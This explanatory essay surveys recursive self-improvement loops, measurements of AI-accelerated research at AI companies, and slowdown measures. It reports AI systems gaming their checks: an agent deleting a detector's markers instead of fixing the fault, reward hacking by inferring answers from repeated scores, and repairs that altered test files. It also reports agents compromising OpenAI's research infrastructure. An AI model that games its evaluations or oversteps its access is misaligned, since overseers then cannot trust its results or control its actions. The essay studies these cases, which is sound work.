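Weng recommends keeping the evaluator and the permission controls where the loop cannot change them, and adding held-out tests, audits of the agent's logs and human review of important decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine case shows why, since the detector depended on markers in code that the agent could edit, and removing the markers was easier than fixing the fault.

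Keeping the scoring separate from the system being scored prevents tampering, but the scores can still reveal information about the correct answers. In an experiment with an automated research agent, Anthropic removed all the correct answers from the agent's working environment. The agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned a score. Anthropic found that allowing unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed it only when extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

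An agent can work out a test's answers from repeated scores, without access to the answer file. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an agent that receives its exact score can change one answer at a time and check whether the score rises or falls. After about 1,000 submissions, it will have identified every answer.

A fixed evaluator also makes a system less general, because people have to supply scored tasks for every new field and the system can improve only at what those tasks measure. The system cannot correct a faulty test either. One of Weco's scoring scripts crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But such a crash would tend to lower an agent's score, so the repair was in the agent's interest and is little evidence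 of its honesty. If the script had been out of reach, no agent could have interfered with it, but the fault would have remained until a person found it.

Shen and colleagues' method lets the evaluators change along with the agents, so that the tests can become more demanding. But a changing evaluator must itself be judged against some standard. Without one, the agents and the evaluators could settle on work that is easy to produce and easy to approve. A more cautious option is to let an agent propose changes to its evaluator and have a person accept or reject them, though the tests could then improve only as fast as people can review the changes.

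## Loops that change the model's training and weights

To get past the limits of a fixed model, a loop has to change the weights, which in practice means training. In outline, a training run is

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_c(\theta_t, D)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the old weights, $D$ for the training data, and $U_c$ for the update procedure that the training code $c$ defines. An automated system can edit the code, produce the data, or run the update itself as one of its steps.

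### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits a 630-line script that trains a small language model. The agent chooses a change, such as a different number of layers, edits the script, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it was not trained on. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the score falls, the agent keeps the edit, and otherwise it restores the old script. In one overnight run, according to VentureBeat, 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

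Karpathy then left the agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. He applied all the helpful ones to a larger model and measured how long it took to train to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The agent probably kept a few useless edits because of selection error. But it never used the larger model in its search, so the gain on that model is good evidence that many of the edits were real improvements. The gain is modest by the project's standards. The record was 3.04 hours in January, and other changes had already saved about an hour before the agent saved 13 minutes. Further changes from autoresearch later helped bring the time down to 1.65 hours, according to a blog post by the software company Apidog.

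Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google and others had used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Kahn (2026) explains in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that those methods mostly choose what to try by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write any code it likes. Karpathy called the older searches "totally useless by comparison". The critics were right that the loop is old, but the agent's proposals are better than those of earlier searches. Even so, only 20 of the 700 changes it tried were useful, a low rate that is practical only because each trial takes five minutes.

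Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do this at scale, with many agents tuning small models and trying the best ideas on larger ones. He called that "just engineering", though he admitted it would be much more complex. I expect the difficulty to be in testing, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out takes a large training run. METR treats autoresearch as an anecdote about what agents can contribute. It suggests that public challenges in training small models quickly are a better source of evidence, because researchers can compare the agents' contributions with human progress over time.

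A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds on a model with 30 billion parameters, a much larger scale than Karpathy's. Four rounds are too few to show whether the gains compound.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The best-known AI system to have sped up the training of a leading model is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. It keeps a pool of programs with their scores. As Weng describes it, a language model with frozen weights receives some of these programs and their results, then proposes edits to sections that people have marked as editable. An evaluator runs each edited program, and the successful ones join the pool for later edits. The model's instructions also evolve. In tests that removed one part at a time, both the evolving instructions and the use of stronger models helped.

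Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication kernel that it runs when training its Gemini models. The new kernel was 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gap between the two figures is easy to explain. If the kernel takes up a share $f$ of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f.$$

A saving of 1% means that the kernel's share of training time, $f$, was about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that, so gains beyond 5% have to come from other parts of the training process. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

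AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so Gemini helped train its successors. But a faster kernel shortens training without making the resulting model better at finding kernels. For the gain to feed back into the search, Google would have to use the saved time for more training and then run AlphaEvolve on the new model. Even then, a 1% saving would add very little to the model's ability.

One advantage of changing training code rather than a particular model's weights is that every later model can benefit. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a paper on training agents, mentions AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can modify a training algorithm so that later runs inherit the improvement.

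### Turning records of work into training data

A harness can also affect the next model's weights through the logs it produces. Suppose the harness of the bug-fixing agent makes it run all the tests after its last edit. The logs will then contain thousands of repairs that end with a test run. If the developers train the next model on the successful repairs, it may learn to run the tests without being instructed to.

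Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, looked for a way to get better records using few resources. Their harness is text added to the task. It lists the agents to use, each one's role and instructions, the information they must pass on, and the order of the steps. In each round, an agent does the task with the current harness, and a judge model compares the result with the previous round's. Another model then rewrites the harness using the judge's past verdicts, but without access to its criteria.

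Each round takes one run and one comparison per task, whereas comparing 20 harnesses with each other would take 20 runs and 190 comparisons. The shortcut relies on the assumption that every harness $H$ has a single quality $u(H)$ on a given task, which determines how often it wins:

$$\Pr(H \text{ beats } H') = \sigma\big(u(H) - u(H')\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so a new harness is better if it would beat the old one more than half the time. A single comparison can still mislead, since a harness that wins 60% of the time loses 40%, so the method keeps the whole history.

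For the experiment, a language model turned job advertisements in finance, robotics and drug research into 30 machine learning assignments. After two rounds of harness improvement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons with the same model on its maximum setting. Claude Opus 4.8 also beat its own higher settings after two rounds, including one that can launch a team of agents and costs about two and a half times as much. However, the new harness raised the cost of running Opus 4.8 on "high" by 69%. Sonnet with its improved harness also did not consistently match Opus 4.7, a better model.

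The final judges used the same criteria that had guided the rewriting, on the same 30 tasks, so some of the gain may come from fitting the work to those criteria. More importantly, nobody trained a model on the records. Lee, Xu and colleagues describe their work as the first half of a loop between harness and model, and the second half, which would change the weights, has not been done. They measured how good the work was but not how much a model would learn from it, and a model learns very little from a flawless run on a task it already does well.

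### HELIX and the use of failures

An August 2026 paper collects failures as well as successes for this reason. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a cycle of building harnesses for a model, training the model on the results, and rebuilding the harnesses, because the updated model may work best with a different one.

To build the harnesses, they took apart four open-source agents and recombined their components. They tested one of the original agents, Pi, and 64 variants of it on 100 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Pi solved 50 tasks and the best variant solved 52, a difference one would expect by chance when picking the best of 64. Twenty-three of the variants solved none.

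Fan and Huang put more weight on the 79 tasks that at least one of the 65 harnesses solved. But using 65 harnesses also meant making 65 attempts at every task. Pi alone solved 72 tasks at least once when it made ten attempts at each, so much of the extra coverage probably comes from repeated attempts rather than the variety of harnesses.

Comparisons between attempts are more useful as training material. In one example, two harnesses repaired the same fault in pytest, a tool for testing software. Both repairs passed the two tests for that fault, but one caused two of the 123 older tests to fail. This pair could be used to train a model to prefer repairs that leave the rest of the program working. Fan and Huang produced 438 training records from 200 such attempts at 20 tasks. Only 63 are clean examples to imitate. The others include 154 pairs of a better and a worse attempt, and 52 examples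 of mistakes for training a critic.

Passing the tests was a poor way to choose which attempts a model should imitate. In the larger set that these records came from, 411 repairs passed, but just 205 of them changed only the program's own code and left no stray files. Forty-eight altered test files. A model trained on all 411 would also have learned to make these unwanted changes.

Fan and Huang did not train an updated model either. They completed only the building stage and prepared the data for the next one. *Harness-S* (November 2026) includes the training. It runs a fixed set of related harnesses on tasks where the basic system fails, then trains a single model on the behaviour that succeeds. The updated model's results help determine which failures to work on next. HarnessX also trains the model alongside its harness. According to *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses*, editing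 the harness alone gave HarnessX an average gain of 14.5% across several benchmarks, and training the model as well added 4.7%.

### SIA: choosing between a harness edit and a weight update

*SIA*, a 2026 paper from the company Hexo Labs, describes a loop that can change either an agent's harness or its model's weights. One model writes a first harness for a given task, and a task agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b does the task. A "feedback agent" then reads the full log of the task agent's work and decides whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights. If it chooses training, it also picks the training method.

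The system trains a small addition to the model, using a common technique called LoRA, and leaves the original weights alone. For a table of weights $W$, it learns two thin tables $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the setting used in SIA, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000, less than 2% as many, so training requires far fewer computing resources.

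The training itself is reinforcement learning. In the method that the feedback agent chose for one of the tasks, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. If four attempts score 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.28, the first three get −0.58 and the last gets 1.73. Training makes the last attempt more likely in future and the others less likely.

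The three test tasks were to match each Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges, to write a fast GPU kernel used in predicting protein structures, and to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | First harness | Best earlier method | Harness edits only | Harness edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
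| GPU kernel, speed score | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training did better on all three tasks, but Weng considers the evidence provisional for two reasons. The feedback agent and the model that writes the first harness are both Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much stronger than gpt-oss-120b. The baselines are also too weak for a clean comparison with other methods.

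The kernel shows the second problem. Training cut its running time by 92%, from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017. But the version made by harness edits alone was more than ten times slower than the best earlier kernel, which took 1,161 microseconds. The kernel produced after training takes about 12% less time than that earlier one. *SIA-W*, a shorter account of a system tested on the same three kinds of task, gives the reduction from training as 19%. Its figures for the other two tasks are closer, at 16 points for the criminal charges and 19% for gene activity.

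The 70.1% accuracy on criminal charges has a worse problem, because during training the system scored the task agent's classification scripts on the test cases. Those scores guided the training, so accuracy on new cases could be lower.

There was also no run with training alone. The feedback agent always began with the harness and turned to training when progress stalled, so nobody can tell how much the harness edits contributed to the final result, or whether a better harness search would have caught up. According to the paper, training builds an understanding of the subject that no harness can provide, but its example from the gene task is weak support for this. The trained model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell cannot contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. The harness search never tried this, but a person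 could have added it to the harness with one sentence of instructions.

The paper also acknowledges a risk in optimising both the harness and the weights against one fixed test. The harness adapts to the current weights, and the weights then adapt to data from a harness that will soon change. The pair can reach a high score that falls sharply when either one changes.

### What the improved model did in the next round

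Weng's point about the stronger helper matters most for recursion. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes every decision, improving gpt-oss-120b does not improve those decisions. The table shows what part the improved model played in each system.

| System | What changed | What proposed or chose the changes | The improved model's part in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | A separate coding agent | None |
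| AlphaEvolve | A kernel for training Gemini | Gemini models with frozen weights | None during the search |
| Recursive Harness Self-Improvement | The harness | A model with fixed weights | None, as no training took place |
| HELIX | The harness, plus a set of training records | A fixed list of combinations | None, as no training took place |
| Harness-S | The weights | A fixed training method | Its results guided further training |
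| SIA | The harness and an addition to the weights | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It attempted the task again and supplied new data |

In these systems, the improved model never took over the job of improving itself. Harness-S and SIA come closest, but their models, like AlphaGo Zero's, contribute only the experience they are trained on.

Putting the trained model in charge would not have helped SIA much, because practice at classifying criminal cases does not teach a model to choose a training method. Recursion is more plausible when the loop trains a model to write code or do machine learning research, since the next round needs those skills. As future work in this direction, SIA proposes recording every choice between a harness edit and a weight update, along with the result, and training the feedback agent on these records across many tasks.

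A direct test would resemble the one Weco ran on its research agents. Researchers would take two versions of a model, from before and after a round of training, have each run the loop on identical copies of a third model, and compare the resulting copies. Training results vary by chance, so each version would need several full runs. Doing this with a leading model would take the resources of a company that trains such models.

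## How far AI companies use AI to build its successors

Anthropic and OpenAI have such resources. In 2026 both companies published measurements of how much of their own research and engineering their models now do, but neither set includes a test of that kind. The reported gains range from less than twofold to 52-fold, mostly because the companies measured different things.

### Anthropic's figures

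The claim that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code is based on the share of lines entering the company's production codebase that its records trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be too low, since the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But it measures only who produced the text, so an engineer who spends an hour working out what a change should do, and rejects two drafts before accepting the third, adds nothing to the human share.

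The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so it is unlikely that anyone would have started them.

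The 52-fold gain comes from an exercise that Anthropic gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to gains in real training runs. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The exercise does show how quickly models overtook people at speeding up a piece of code with a clear test.

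Choosing what to do next is closer to the part of research that people still control. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's choice was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

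The researcher had gone wrong in every case, so a model that won half the comparisons would not have shown equal judgment. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons. If a day's work contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall. The share would be lower for good researchers, who presumably choose well more often than badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because it compares models on the same moments, but a Claude judge may prefer the kind of suggestion that Claude makes.

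In Anthropic's most ambitious example, Claude agents chose their own experiments to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

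### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. The calculation starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is a researcher's total output, $q_n$ is the amount of code and $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. The exponent $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$.

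The formula assumes a particular relation between coding and other work, but the estimated gain in total output hardly depends on it. If more code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so an hour of coding would have to be about 23 times as productive to give eight times the code. The time saved would raise their total output by a factor of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would code nearly all day, so an hour of coding would need to be only about 4 times as productive, and total output would rise by a factor of 3.07.

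The more important question is whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, and dividing by it reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the gain in research output falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. People with access to AI are also tempted to write code that is barely useful. At METR, people had redone a project's entire statistical method for one check. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times as a reasonable estimate of the gain from coding agents, excluding any help with other work.

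The company's progress rises by less than its researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with the 0.55 power of research labour. With the 2.83 from the simple formula, this gives

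$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77.$$

So the same change in how people work looks very different depending on where one measures it:

| Quantity | Increase | Why the next figure is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 times | Coding is only part of research |
| Output per researcher | About 2.8 times | Research also needs computing power |
| Pace of progress, with the same computing power | About 1.8 times | – |

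Under this rule, progress would double only once each researcher's output rose about 3.5-fold. Neither exponent comes from Anthropic's data, and a company whose researchers spend most of their time on something other than code would need a different $\beta$. The table shows roughly how the quantities relate, and its last figure could easily be wrong by a few tenths.

### Time saved and value gained

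Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Yet in April the company wrote in that model's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Both statements can be true, since individual output is different from the company's overall progress. By Kwa's rule, though, 4 times the output would more than double the pace, so the staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

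Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for publishing the 4x figure without saying what question people were asked or how long they had spent answering it. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, as METR found in its 2025 trial, where experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

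Even accurate estimates of time saved would overstate the benefit. Suppose an agent takes twenty minutes to make an interactive chart that would take a researcher eight hours by hand. That is a 24-fold speedup, but if the chart is worth only half an hour of the researcher's time, the real gain is ten minutes. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that people would not have done otherwise, including similar dashboards.

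METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents thought the increase in value had been 1.3 times one year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 times one year later. METR had some doubts about the value estimates too.

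### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives figures on how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

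These figures measure what goes into the research. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that finds a serious bug, and nobody knows how many hours of agent time are worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

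The company's records of what agents do are more useful here. The company sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and all six grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest at the start of the year. Technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Agents succeeded more often than before, as judged by another AI system, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

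OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition does not require the intern to work without help, so the frequent interventions are compatible with it, but they show that the system still needs supervision.

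### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from outside the companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

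METR started with an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so that people can compare models from different years. It plotted Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025:

$$\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

If the score had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19, so Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one. The plot included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, so anyone who follows only public releases sees the trend late. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the company had shortly before estimated a factor of 1.7, rather than 1.9, without the newest models.

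The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the choice of method matters more. How much ability a point on the index represents depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. With the same results, different assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

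When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Drawing also on the interviews and internal data, METR judged overall that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

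That is a wide range, but even the low end would be a real change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The measurement could be too high, because benchmarks favour work that a program can check and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025, so a comparison with that period leaves out part of its contribution.

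### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster, which left AI assistance, hiring and other changes in how the company worked as possible causes of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share would mean that AI added about a quarter of the old pace.

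The 80% figure is a judgment, and nobody tested it by having half of Anthropic work without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR gave these answers very little weight. At Kwa's exponent of 0.55, a twelvefold gain per person would raise the pace of progress almost fourfold. That would be hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing twice as fast, unless computing power limits research much more than Kwa's rule implies.

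People also still directed most of the work. METR learned that AI sped up work mainly by assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The assessment is good evidence that AI-assisted development has become faster, but it does not establish whether each model's extra ability shortens the work on the next one.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did not control METR's conclusions, and METR could say where a redaction mattered. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more information. Without the analysis,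 readers cannot judge whether that view should have changed again.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This concern is reasonable if the details describe training methods, but less so for a plain estimate of how much the company has sped up. METR said the redactions also limited what it could publish about the speedup.

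The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report had already differed in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

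Anthropic uses a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody can say exactly when the pace doubled. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will probably act well after it has happened.

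### A specialist term becomes a company goal

Until recently, mainly people who argued about Yudkowsky and Good used the term "recursive self-improvement". According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. In 2026 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on it, and in June Anthropic's essay brought the term into the general news. By September the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had noticed that OpenAI's report used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out, and joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

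Like artificial general intelligence (AGI), recursive self-improvement (RSI) became a goal before people agreed on its meaning. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy. OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", as if it were a matter of degree, and treats its supervised research intern as a step along the way. News reports have also loosened Anthropic's definition. Scientific American requires only that systems can build their successors with "little human input", which is a much weaker requirement than full autonomy.

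These choices affect what a company can truthfully claim. Suppose AI makes a company progress five times as fast, but a committee of ten people still approves each training run. The company has not achieved recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition, but has mostly achieved it by OpenAI's usage. The first section's test is whether the improved models make the search for further improvements better, which can't be determined from the speed or the committee.

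OpenAI wants a law that would require companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly. Such a law would need to specify what to track, because the term itself is too vague, a problem Lorica (2026) also raises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures for this purpose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. Others would show whether safety work is speeding up as much as capabilities work, and whether people can still oversee research as it gets faster. A single measure would be easy to misread. For example, the share spent on capital could rise because AI has replaced researchers or because chips have become more expensive.

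### Reasons for doubt, and the companies' replies

One reason for doubt is that people still choose the problems, which may be the most important part of the research. Anthropic replies that great ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also argues that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

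This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't speed up research without good judgment, but a weaker answer to the claim that people will remain the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole can speed up. If choosing and checking take 10% of the time and everything else becomes instant, the work goes only 10 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit in a small way, since its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review every change first. In a test on past incidents on its website, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, so people would still have had to catch the rest.

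Physical limits are harder to remove through automation. Better software doesn't build chip factories or power lines, and some things can be learned only by waiting for results. Anthropic accepts most of this. It lists chip production and electricity among the things that could stall progress, and notes that more intelligence is not enough to learn what a drug does over decades of use. But it expects that if AI development were fully automated, the pace of development would depend only on the supply of computing power and how efficiently the systems used it. Anthropic thinks robotics might then follow quickly, while industry, markets and long-term drug testing would not speed up at once.

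Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and compilers have long compiled their own code. These tools were already in use in 2024 and early 2025, the period with which METR compared Anthropic's recent progress, so they cannot explain why the pace has changed since. This history is a reason not to call the change a sudden break, but a gradual process can still accelerate.

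The word "self" is open to a simpler objection. When Claude helps train the next Claude, it does not change its own weights, and hundreds of people and many machines take part. Anthropic's essay makes the process sound more personal when it describes a possible future in which each new version of Claude is built "by the version before it, without human involvement". For now, it is most accurate to say that a company is improving its products and its way of making them, partly by using the models it has already made.

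### Attempts to slow the loop

Both companies have nevertheless begun to treat the speed of this process as a danger. On the weekend OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in an essay dated 12 September.

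OpenAI has slowed some of its own research in response to security concerns. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it further limited where researchers could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, whose use rose by 17%. This offset about 85% of the drop, so total use fell by only about 2%.

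On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also stop the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

A third measure acts directly on the loop in which models help build their successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so that its staff can test the model first. This delays research by less than 14 days because the previous model can still help. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, the company would lose only about a day and a half of progress. The delay would be greater if new models brought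 larger gains, but testing would also be most valuable then.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. OpenAI's experience suggests one reason for the difference. During the six weeks, researchers can use the computers for smaller experiments and apply what they learn to the model that starts training in January.

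## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

How much a few weeks' delay matters depends on how much each gain in AI contributes to the next. Good's 1965 argument requires this contribution to be large, but he never stated that premise.

Yudkowsky's example of an optimising compiler that compiles its own code shows how self-improvement can stall when each improvement doesn't make the next one easier, even if the rest of the loop works. He assumed that extra speed would uncover further improvements, and the total gain still stopped at 25%. A real compiler would normally stop improving after the first pass. Running faster doesn't give it new ways to speed up code, so if engineers use the faster copy to compile the same source code again, they get an identical program in less time.

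### From Chalmers's premise to returns on reinvestment

David Chalmers stated the premise explicitly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010): an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers suspected the gains might be even larger. He thought the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet enough to determine whether someone could design a computer.

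The comparison shows that a little more ability can matter a great deal when an important idea is within reach, but it gives no reason to think such ideas will still be within reach after the hundredth improvement. "10% more intelligent" is also hard to interpret. Intelligence has no natural unit, so the same series of machines could show steady growth on one scale and a slowdown on another.

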